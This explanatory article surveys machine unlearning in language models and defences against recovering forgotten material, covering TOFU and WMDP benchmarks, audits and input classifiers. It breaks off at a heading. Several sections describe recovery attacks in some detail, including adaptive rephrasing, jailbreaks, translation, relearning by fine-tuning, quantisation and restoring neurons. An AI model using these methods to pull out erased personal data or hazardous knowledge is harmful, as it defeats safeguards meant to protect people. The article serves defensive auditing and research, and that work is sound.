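# Defending unlearned language models against attempts to recover what they were made to forget: input checks, access control, output monitoring, audits and logs

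## How unlearning works, how it is reversed and where safeguards can act

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained AI model stop showing chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to predict text from huge collections of it and store what they learn in billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Some of the demand for unlearning comes from people and publishers who want developers to delete personal data or copyrighted text, backed in Europe by a legal right to erasure. Developers also want models that cannot help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. Retraining a model without the unwanted material costs far too much to repeat for every request.

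Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define the goal of unlearning strictly: the updated system should neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. A tester can check whether the model exhibits the knowledge by questioning it. Checking whether the model retains the knowledge is much harder, because it may stop giving an answer while its weights still hold what it needs to produce one. A recovery attempt is any effort to make an unlearned model show the forgotten knowledge again.

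Suppose a company sells access to a language model. Customers send text and get text back, and the weights stay on the company's machines. The company has made the model forget two invented novelists from *TOFU*, a test by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained language models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. One of the 200 is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. No real text mentions Montenegro, so the model can only have learned about this author from those 20 pairs.

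The 40 pairs about the two novelists, one of whom is Montenegro, are the forget set, the data whose influence the company wants to remove. The 3,960 pairs about everyone else are the retain set, the data whose influence it wants to keep.

### Two ways of changing the weights

The most direct method penalises the forgotten answers. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, step by step, so that the right answer becomes more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, so that "historical fiction" becomes less probable after a question about Montenegro. Most versions add ordinary training on the retain set and minimise

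$$L_{retain}(\theta) - \lambda \, L_{forget}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights, each L for the model's average error on one of the two sets, and λ for how hard the developer pushes. Because of the minus sign, a larger error on the forget set counts as progress. If λ is too small the answers survive, and if it is too large the damage spreads: Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after only two passes through the forget set.

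However, running training backwards does not exactly undo it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues point out in their July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that the weights are not a sum of separate contributions from separate documents, so nobody can subtract one document's share. They also describe a "squeezing effect". The probabilities a language model assigns to the possible next words must add up to one, so making one wording less likely makes others more likely, and these may include paraphrases of the answer the developer wanted gone.

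The second common method scrambles the model's internal representations of the topic, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, rather than targeting its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). For text on the unwanted topic, training pushes the numbers at a chosen layer towards a large multiple of one fixed random direction, which leaves later layers with little usable information. A second training term keeps the numbers for harmless text close to those of the original model. The procedure changes only three layers.

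### Two benchmarks and what their scores mean

TOFU's measure of forgetting starts with a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set. The tester takes a reworded correct answer ("Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and several false ones of the same form ("... is Romance"), then divides the average probability the model gives the false answers by the probability it gives the correct one, adjusting for length. If the false answers average 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.20, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still favours the correct answer.

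A model never trained on Montenegro would not score exactly 1 either. So Maini and colleagues train a reference model on the retain set alone and compare its ratios with the unlearned model's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value is the "forget quality". By convention, a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from one never trained on the data. None of their four methods exceeded 0.05 in the two-author version, even after ten training passes. These failures are stronger evidence than a p-value above 0.05 would have been, because a sample of only 40 questions can hide a real difference.

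The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues chose material next to the dangerous knowledge (precursors, neighbouring topics, components) so that the benchmark would not become a manual. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7% on the biology part before unlearning with RMU and 31.2% after it, while its score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU was less precise on subjects close to the hazardous material, and scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

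WMDP is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked it against 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on those was similar to its WMDP accuracy both before and after unlearning. However, the score shows only which of four answer letters the model ranks highest when asked in one standard way.

### Suppression and removal

That last limitation leads to the distinction between suppression, which stops a model from expressing knowledge it still holds, and removal, which leaves the model as if it had never learned the knowledge. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend, with gradient ascent meant for removal and RMU for suppression. They argue that methods meant for removal may in practice only suppress knowledge. Models unlearned by gradient ascent still produce forgotten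 content under adversarial prompting, and further training can restore that content even when the new data does not contain it.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But they conceded that a method that changes only three layers may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it. Later tests supported this concession more than the classifier result, as testers with access to the weights restored an unlearned model's biology score to its old level.

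Shankar and colleagues replace the two-way split with three levels. Under behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the forgotten material when people ask in ordinary ways. Under representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are also weaker, though partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting means that the model is equivalent, in both its internals and its behaviour, to one trained from scratch without the forget set. They found no method that reliably reaches the third level. They place 12 of the 13 gradient-based variants they compared at the first level and describe the other as approaching the second. They based these placements on reading other people's experiments, so any single label may be open to dispute, but the overall pattern agrees with what Ren and colleagues found a year earlier.

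Exact methods exist. One divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only part of the training. The overhead is prohibitive for large language models. The company in the example also cannot confirm true forgetting by comparing its model with a retrained one, as a TOFU tester can, unless it pays for the retraining it wanted to avoid.

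Even true forgetting would not fully protect some topics. Nobody can deduce Montenegro's genre from other facts, but Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a deleted capability, in chemistry for example, by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They therefore think unlearning is better suited to deleting particular data than to controlling what a model can do.

### What each level of access permits

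How much an outsider can recover depends on the access the provider gives them. A customer with query access can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to rephrase questions, retry them and use software to search for wordings that work. Recovery may not take much skill. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a weak adversary who asks plain questions in varied formats, with no optimisation, and still finds that unlearning methods perform poorly. Some interfaces also return the probabilities behind each word, which reveal more than the text alone.

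With fine-tuning access, the customer can also upload examples, have the provider train a private copy of the model on them, and query that copy without holding its weights. This allows relearning, which means recovering forgotten material through further training. A small set of examples can be enough.

Weight access means having the model's parameters. Someone who has them can do everything above in private and without limit, and can also inspect or alter the model's internals. For example, *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that compressing the weights to lower numerical precision, which requires no new training, can make forgotten material easier to extract.

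Published studies label these levels inconsistently, which matters when comparing their results. *FIT to Forget* classifies relearning as a "black-box" attack, the usual term for an attack from outside. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) classifies it as "white-box", where the attacker holds the model. Shankar and colleagues add a "gray-box" level between the two, but define it by what the attacker knows, such as the model's architecture or that it has been unlearned, rather than by what the provider permits. The terms query access, fine-tuning access and weight access avoid this confusion because each names something a provider grants or withholds.

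### The path of one request

When a customer asks a question about Montenegro, the provider can intervene at several points before the answer reaches them. It can also test the model before any customer uses it.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the provider examines |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Before release and after every change to the model | What the model still reveals under a planned series of tests |
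| Identity and permissions | Before the request | Who the customer is, which model they may use, whether they may fine-tune it |
| Input check | Before the model answers | The wording of the request |
| The unlearned model | While it answers | Nothing; unlearning itself is the barrier |
| Output check | Before or while the customer receives the answer | The wording of the answer |
| Log | Afterwards | The request alongside earlier ones from the same conversation or account |

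An attacker's permissions determine which other safeguards they face. Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, after checking their identity and intentions as a bank would. This lets defenders keep the knowledge they need. But the original stays in service, and anyone who obtains an approved account can use it without reversing any unlearning.

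An input check that looks for Montenegro's name will miss a question that identifies the novelist some other way. An output check does not depend on how the customer asked, but it has to recognise the forbidden answer. In one design that Ren and colleagues describe, the system retrieves the closest match from the forget set and blocks its key phrases as the model writes. This requires the provider to store the material it agreed to make the model forget, which may be acceptable for hazardous biology but may defeat the purpose when a person has asked for erasure.

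Designs like this one make unlearning hard to distinguish from filtering, since some published "unlearning" methods leave the model's weights unchanged and add only a classifier or an instruction.

Logs help counter decomposition, in which someone splits a forbidden task into several requests that each look harmless. In stateful monitoring, the provider judges each request together with the earlier ones. If the provider reads the log only later, it can still close the account, but the user already has the answers.

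The company has to repeat the audit because a later deletion or round of fine-tuning may revive something it removed earlier. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) checks for this on TOFU by computing forget quality over all deletions so far, so the score drops if previously deleted material resurfaces.

When a provider publishes an unlearned model's weights, every copy includes the unlearning. Li and colleagues expect this to limit misuse of an open model used as released, but concede that it does not address relearning by someone who has the weights. Of the safeguards around the model, only the audit before release still helps, because permissions, input and output checks, and logs run on the provider's machines, which someone running their own copy does not use. A later audit may reveal a problem, but the provider cannot recall the copies. If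 the original model is already public, unlearning in a newer version does not protect the information in the original.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of recovery attempts that meet the study's own threshold for success. The threshold can affect this rate as much as the attack does. Suppose a tester asks a model 40 questions about the forgotten material, ten times each. If one correct answer in ten tries counts as success and the model manages this on 12 questions, the rate is 30%. If only the first try counts and the model gets 3 questions right, the rate for the same model is 7.5%.

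Evaluating a detector requires both its recall, the share of real attempts it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent requests it flags. When attempts are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Say the company receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 20 are recovery attempts, and its input check flags 18 of those and 100 of the 9,980 innocent requests. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is about 1%, but only 18 of the 118 flagged requests, roughly one in seven, are real attempts.

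Most detectors give each request a score, and the provider chooses the cut-off. Lowering it raises both recall and false positives. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a detector's performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen recovery attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent request. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two attempts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent requests score 0.6 and 0.2, the attempt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because a busy service may tolerate only a tiny false-positive rate, and recall at the cut-off that achieves it can be poor.

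## Audits of unlearned models: how much comes back under testing

Before the company in the example releases its model, it needs to know whether a customer could still get Montenegro's genre out of it. In a behavioural audit, an auditor questions the model to find out. The auditor first chooses target questions, usually those in the forget set, writes down the true answer to each, and asks them plainly. The next step is adaptive questioning, in which a second language model rewrites a question, receives a score for how close the reply came to the true answer, and rewrites the question again. Another language model, called the judge, usually assigns the scores.

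A leakage rate means little without two comparisons. The original model, tested in the same way before unlearning, shows how much there was to recover. A model never trained on the forget set shows how often the procedure reports a leak where nothing can leak, because the model guessed well or the judge was lenient. If the attack succeeds at rate *u* on the unlearned model, *o* on the original and *n* on the never-trained one, then

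$$\frac{u-n}{o-n}$$

is a rough estimate of the share of the knowledge that came back. The company has no never-trained model to compare with, but it has a cheaper substitute. It can invent a few more novelists after training, write "true" answers for them, and count how many leaks the judge reports about people the model has never met.

### Low scores on plain questions

Scoring only a model's written answers can make it seem to have forgotten more than it has. If an unlearned model answers a WMDP question in the wrong format, the scoring program can't find one of the four answer letters and counts the reply as a guess, with an expected accuracy of 25%. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that this accounts for the low accuracy of some unlearned models. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking the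 probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, which a provider can always do on its own machines.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written for the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose an answer by its letter. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probability of each answer's full text, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first most of the time on the questions they had each answered correctly before unlearning.

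Testers also tend to record only the model's single most probable reply, whereas a deployed chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with almost all existing unlearning methods, forgotten material reliably resurfaces under ordinary random sampling, even in models that look clean when judged by their most probable reply. Auditors therefore have to sample many replies, using the settings customers will get.

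### An audit with eight styles of attack

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran an audit of the size the company needs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on all 200 TOFU authors and then made it forget two of them, a forget set of 40 questions. They used RMU and three methods related to gradient ascent. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to a frozen copy of the model, which makes training more stable than it is with plain gradient ascent. SimNPO doesn't use the frozen copy, and AltPO also rewards plausible answers that differ from the true one.

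All four methods easily passed TOFU's own test, which requires a forget quality above 0.05. NPO and AltPO scored 0.919, SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then had another Llama model write adversarial versions of each question in eight styles and revise the versions that failed, which needs only query access. Across the 320 combinations of question and style, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against what they call the "unprotected base model". The highest success rate among the three methods with forget quality above 0.91 was therefore 75.3%. The abstract pairs forget quality above 0.91 with success rates of up to 84.3%, but the 84.3% is for RMU, which scored lower on forget quality.

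Multiple-choice versions of the questions succeeded 45% to 70% of the time, while the two styles meant to override the model's usual behaviour succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time. The unlearning methods also leaked on different questions. When Gupta and colleagues compared leakage scores across the 320 combinations, no two methods had a correlation above 0.29, and one pair's was slightly negative. A provider that uses AltPO therefore cannot rely on an audit of NPO, even one that tested the same facts.

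They left out two other methods, which steer the model through its input without changing its weights. The forget quality of both fell below 0.01 when there were 20 authors to forget, so there was little apparent forgetting for an attack to reverse.

Plain questions in other languages recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The team's November 2026 account for Microsoft Research, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, summarized the study as showing a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

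### Whether the success rate measures leakage

The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The automatic judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. One of them read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. When asked about the parents of an invented novelist, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one model said they were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the reply scored 0.739. Another model named the wrong genre for a second invented novelist, Nikolai Abilov, and its reply scored 0.213, which counted as a leak. A reply that correctly answered a question about Abilov's identity scored 0.190 and did not count as one.

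Moving the threshold would not fix this, because four of the five replies that the human reader marked as clear leaks scored lower than the made-up parents. Ten cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the sample was not random, because Gupta and colleagues chose the cases to cover every method and style.

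They also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between the reply and the true answer, and found a correlation of 0.924 over all 1,280 replies. But word overlap has the same weakness as the judge. A sentence that gives a man's father and mother the wrong jobs shares most of its words with the correct sentence, so the two measures can agree closely and both be wrong.

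A more serious gap is that Gupta and colleagues did not run the attacks on a control model trained without the two authors. Forget quality does use such a model, but only for plain questions. The control matters because some of the facts are easy to guess from the names. In their main example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 gives Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, and another reply in the human check correctly identifies Basil as male. The control's score could greatly change the estimate of how much knowledge came back. The NPO model scored 72.8% and the original 87.5%, so if the control scored 10%, about 81% of the knowledge would have come back. If it scored 60%, the share would be about 47%.

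Even the 87.5% is in some doubt, because Gupta and colleagues do not define the "unprotected base model". The term most naturally means the model that had learned all 200 authors, before any unlearning. If they meant Llama as Meta released it, which had not been trained on these authors, then 87.5% would be the false alarm rate and the attack rates would be no evidence of recovery.

Individual replies are better evidence than the averages here. The model unlearned with NPO reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the artistic skills of Abilov's father and the sociological expertise of his mother shaped his style, none of which was in the question. A model that had never seen the sentence could not have produced it by luck. The audit therefore shows that some knowledge survived a method with excellent forget quality, but not how much.

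The low figure for other languages has similar problems. Gupta and colleagues scored those replies by word overlap alone, with a threshold of 0.3, and they warn that the two kinds of rate are not equivalent. They do not describe translating the replies before scoring them, and a correct reply in Arabic script would share almost no words with an English answer. They also report no figure for the original model in these languages, and that model may be worse at recalling facts in Hindi that it learned in English.

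### A questioner that learns from the replies

Gupta and colleagues took their questioning method from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). In the original version, the language model Qwen2.5-7B writes the questions and judges the replies. For each forgotten fact, it produces up to 4,220 versions of the question over five rounds, and each round builds on the versions that came closest to recovering the fact in the previous round. The search stops at the first leak. *REBEL* compared this method with asking the plain question once and with drawing up to 1,000 random replies without revising the question. The main test ran on Llama models with about a billion parameters, using 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors.

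| Unlearning method | Plain question, once | 1,000 replies, no revision | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.25% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30.0% |
| "I don't know" training, preference version | 0% | 4.75% | 22.0% |
| "I don't know" training, direct version | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22.0% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

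The judge in this study usually counted a reply scoring around 0.8 as no leak, a much stricter standard than that of Gupta and colleagues, who counted a fifth of the full score as a leak. This probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. In the later audit, by Gupta and colleagues, direct questions, the least disguised of the eight styles, succeeded 80% of the time against SimNPO. Plain questions succeeded 2% of the time in the earlier audit. The models and forget sets also differ, but not obviously by enough to produce a fortyfold gap.

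Strict testing also introduces errors. In one exchange published by Rybak and colleagues, the model was asked where an author grew up and correctly answered Karachi, but the judge recorded no leak. By the next round, the questioner had put the word "Karachi" into the question. It could do this because the questioning model is given the true answer and told not to reveal it. The revised-question column therefore shows what some wording can draw out of the model, which is reasonable for an auditor to test, but it overstates what a customer without the answer would find in the same number of tries.

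On WMDP, the same loop reached 93% against one method, on 100 biology questions where plain questioning had scored between 21% and 32%. These numbers need more caution than the TOFU ones because the search ends as soon as the model ranks the right letter first, and with four letters, a model that knows nothing will do that fairly often. If each rewording had an independent 25% chance of success, ten rewordings would succeed 94% of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, and the most resistant model stayed at 31%, so luck cannot explain all of the results. But neither Rybak and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested a model that lacked the knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the 93% is recovery.

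Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because any luck in the procedure affects all the methods. NPO and SimNPO have nearly the same standard forgetting score on the biology questions (0.73 and 0.75), and fine-tuning restores their knowledge at a similar pace. But adaptive questions succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU the order reversed, with 36.25% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. A provider would therefore learn almost nothing from the standard scores about which of the two better resists questioning.

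### How many clean replies are enough

Suppose the company asks its 40 questions once each and nothing leaks. The true leakage rate need not be zero. If every try has the same chance *p* of a leak, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing none in 40 is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

so a clean result still allows a leakage rate of about 7% at 95% confidence. To bring the bound down to 1%, the company needs about 300 clean tries, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

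A leak rate that looks negligible in an audit can make recovery nearly certain for an attacker who keeps asking. If each try has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sending 300 requests is not unusual for a paying customer with a short program.

Both calculations assume a constant chance of a leak, but Rybak and colleagues' results show that the chance varies. If each of the 400 facts had had a 1% chance of leaking per reply, virtually all of them would have leaked from the NPO model within 1,000 replies, but 81% never did. Some facts leak readily and others hardly ever, so an auditor who collects 300 replies to one question learns about that question but little about the other 39.

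An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption more seriously. Each reply helps the attacker choose the next question, so the chance of success rises during the attack, and testing with fixed questions can't show how fast. Against RMU, 1,000 replies without revising the questions recovered 1.75% of the facts, and revising them recovered 16.5%. The comparison is uneven because the search with revised questions had about four times as many tries and was given the answers. But for this model, drawing more replies without revision had almost stopped helping, since going from 500 to 1,000 added half a percentage point. An auditor can bound the leakage rate for a particular questioner with a particular budget, but that bound does not apply to a cleverer questioner.

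### Retraining on part of the forget set

If questions alone cannot settle whether knowledge is gone, an auditor with access to the model's weights can try to bring it back by training. But Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some audits give the model substantial new information during the test, so it may answer correctly from what it just learned rather than from what it retained. They also found that results vary a lot from task to task.

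Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that retrains the model without re-teaching it the facts being tested. They split the forget set into two parts, T and V, so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. After the developer makes the model unlearn both parts, the auditor retrains it on T and questions it on V. The retraining included nothing about V, so any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights.

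The test depends on splitting the facts so that those in one part give no clue to those in the other. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the researchers' summary of their work, describes four datasets split this way. One pairs historical events with their years. Another uses exam questions and never puts the same subject in both parts. A third is a version of WMDP without duplicate facts or questions that test skill. The cleanest pairs randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years, so knowing some of the years doesn't help in guessing the others. The researchers first taught these pairs to the model.

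None of the unlearning techniques the researchers tried removed a significant fraction of the information. Retraining brought accuracy on V back to 88% of its level before unlearning, 凤凰网 reports. To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge known to be present, the researchers taught the birthdays to one set of a model's layers, then ran gradient ascent only on other layers, which left the original traces in place. Retraining on T recovered the information, according to their post, whose results were later updated.

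The test has since become a standard for developing new methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on 80% of each forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, close to guessing, but retraining raised it to 54.6%, reversing about nine-tenths of the drop. With the best variant of their own method, retraining raised the score from 25.9% to only 31.6%, reversing less than a fifth of the drop. On the biology part, the score for that variant rose from 22.8% to 26.4%.

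Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation for the fragility. A model's internal representations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest. Most unlearning methods push along the few large directions, and these are the ones that retraining reverses first. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining undoes along a direction with variance σ² after *T* steps as roughly

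$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

with *c* a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. Their method therefore makes its changes along the small directions.

The formula also implies that an auditor who retrains a model only briefly may conclude that knowledge is gone when it is just slow to return. Xiao and colleagues argue that longer training would not reliably restore the small directions either, because the effects of different examples cancel out, but their argument relies on the same simplified model. Deeb and Roger's post describes a related problem. If a developer makes a model hard to fine-tune in general, retraining on T fails whether or not V is still there. They therefore define the test as a contest with an attacker who may use any method, rather than as one fixed training recipe.

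Other changes to the model can reveal hidden knowledge without any training on facts. Shone and Dunlap took some of their unlearned models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, and returned a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning. According to 凤凰网, some of the suppressed right answers then ranked first again. For two of the methods, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction of change that unlearning had added to the model's internal signals, and the share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A change this small could hardly have added the answers, so they must have remained in the rest of the model.

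All these tests need access to the weights or the ability to train the model, and a provider always has both. Customers with fine-tuning access can attempt similar retraining, so the retraining test helps show what they could recover as well as how much was removed.

### Auditing the model that customers will use

Companies usually compress a model before serving it to save memory and money, often by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports that compression can bring back forgotten material, which a developer who tests only at full precision will miss.

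*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why compression can undo unlearning. Compression to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for a weight, apart from a scaling factor, and rounds each weight to the nearest. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. Unlearning spreads its changes across all 8 billion weights and typically moves each by around a millionth. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that a method that must limit damage to other knowledge can move the average weight by at most 0.0000022, about 1/380 of the gap. A change that small alters the rounded value only if the weight was already very close to a rounding boundary. Nearly all weights therefore round to the value they would have had without unlearning, and the compressed model ends up close to a compressed copy of the original.

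Estimates of how much knowledge returns vary widely. Sadhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 4-bit compression recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. They measured a far smaller effect themselves, with accuracy on the biology questions rising by up to 5 percentage points according to their abstract and by 6 to 7 according to their introduction. They also found methods whose forgetting survived compression, but mostly because these methods had removed little knowledge. Across 94 experiments, preference-based methods such as NPO had reduced accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points before compression. An auditor who looks only at the difference that compression makes would rate these methods highly, so the audit report also needs to include the accuracy before unlearning.

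The effect is avoidable. Sadhu and colleagues concentrated the changes on about 3% of the weights and made each change large enough to cross the nearest rounding boundary. Compression then lowered accuracy on the forgotten material by a further 4 points.

Even a modest effect means the audit must test the compressed model, with the sampling settings and surrounding instructions that customers will get. A routine update is reason to repeat the audit, since Xiao and colleagues note earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. These audits take a lot of computing power. Gupta and colleagues limited their attacks to 40 questions for this reason, even though their model was far smaller than most commercial ones.

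*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports an attempt to restore biology knowledge by removing the internal direction that makes a model refuse requests, with matched and random directions removed as controls. On the one model where the experiment worked as intended, a variant of RMU, no knowledge came back, and the confidence interval ruled out any gain above 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model was not just refusing to answer, but it doesn't show whether retraining would have restored the knowledge, as it did with ordinary RMU in Xiao and colleagues' test. Several of the other models were so badly damaged that the researchers could not measure refusal, and a model in that state will pass a leakage test because of the damage, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

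Audits also cover only what the auditor thought to test. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, show that deleting one person or brand can damage what a model knows about another that nobody named, and that someone can choose deletion requests to cause this on purpose. The usual check covers only the requested names, so the deletion appears to have succeeded. The company should therefore also question its model about some of the other 198 novelists and about subjects unrelated to fiction. Training records can be forged, so the company cannot offer them to an outside auditor in place of these tests.

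## Benchmark experiments with checks on incoming requests

When an audit finds questions that still draw out forgotten material, an input check can try to stop them before they reach the model.

A web form field usually has a narrow purpose, so a program can test a postcode, for example, against a fixed pattern and reject everything else. A chatbot has to accept any sentence, and there are unlimited ways to ask for Montenegro's genre. A user can misspell the name, write in Portuguese or describe the novelist without naming anyone, and all of these are valid requests. The check has to recognise the topic however the user phrases it, while letting through nearly identical questions about the other 198 novelists.

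### Matching names

The simplest check searches each request for the forgotten names, but some TOFU questions leave out the name because it is the answer. One example in *Cascade* (2026) gives an author's birth date, birthplace and subject and asks for the name, which is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented writer on leadership. The unlearned model may not withhold the name either. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), models unlearned with four common methods, including NPO and RMU, still gave Hsiao's full name when the question was paraphrased.

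A more flexible check prompts a language model with the list of names to judge whether the request is about any of them. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, tested such a check, adapted from one that Thaker and colleagues had applied to answers in 2024. The test included 400 questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten. Llama-3-8B flagged 50.7% of these questions and 14.8% of those about the other 180 authors. The older Llama-2-7B flagged 18.0% and 1.8%. Both models are small and dated, and a current one would probably match names far better. But it would still not recognise Hsiao from a birth date, because the authors are invented and the model has never learned anything about them.

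### Classifiers that read activations

A provider can also train a small classifier to recognise the forgotten topic from the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it reads a request.

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier built on the second-to-last layer of OPT-2.7B, a small open model. For the version of TOFU with two authors to forget, the training data contained 880 requests about those authors and 86,449 others. It included paraphrases, requests padded with irrelevant text, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. Across forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors, the classifier missed at most 4.3% of the altered requests about forgotten authors and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of any group of other requests. It made no errors on the original questions, but it had trained on them. The altered test requests were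 also of the same kinds as those in training, so the low error rates may not carry over to other kinds of rewording.

Translation was one such gap for a similar classifier. Pan and Wang trained a linear classifier on the last layer of a language model, using the forget and retain questions in English, and then tested it in six other languages. They compared it with their own system, ICCU, which converts each forget question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. ICCU groups the questions by embedding, and a language model writes a short rule describing each group. The system discards the questions and keeps the rules and the centre of each group. When a request arrives, the software measures its distance to the nearest centre. If the distance is large, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, a language model reads the three nearest rules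 and decides whether the request matches any of them. If it does, the user gets a refusal.

The table gives the share of questions each system refused, with 20 authors to forget.

| Questions | Linear classifier, forgotten authors | Linear classifier, other authors | ICCU, forgotten authors | ICCU, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrased English | 92.0% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 1.4% |
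| Spanish | 71.7% | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.2% | 0.1% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 0.2% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Chinese | 6.7% | 0.6% | 90.7% | 27.7% |

The classifier scored perfectly in plain English, but it was tested on the same questions it was trained on. In Chinese, it let through more than nine in ten questions about forgotten authors. ICCU still caught these questions because its embedding model handles many languages, but it also refused more than a quarter of the Chinese questions about other authors. Pan and Wang think the two groups of authors lie too close together in the embedding space when the questions are in Chinese.

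Two kinds of jailbreak made no difference to ICCU, which refused 94% of the questions about forgotten authors under one and 95% under the other. The jailbreaks changed the text around each question but not the question itself, and ICCU responds to the question's topic.

### Adding more forget requests

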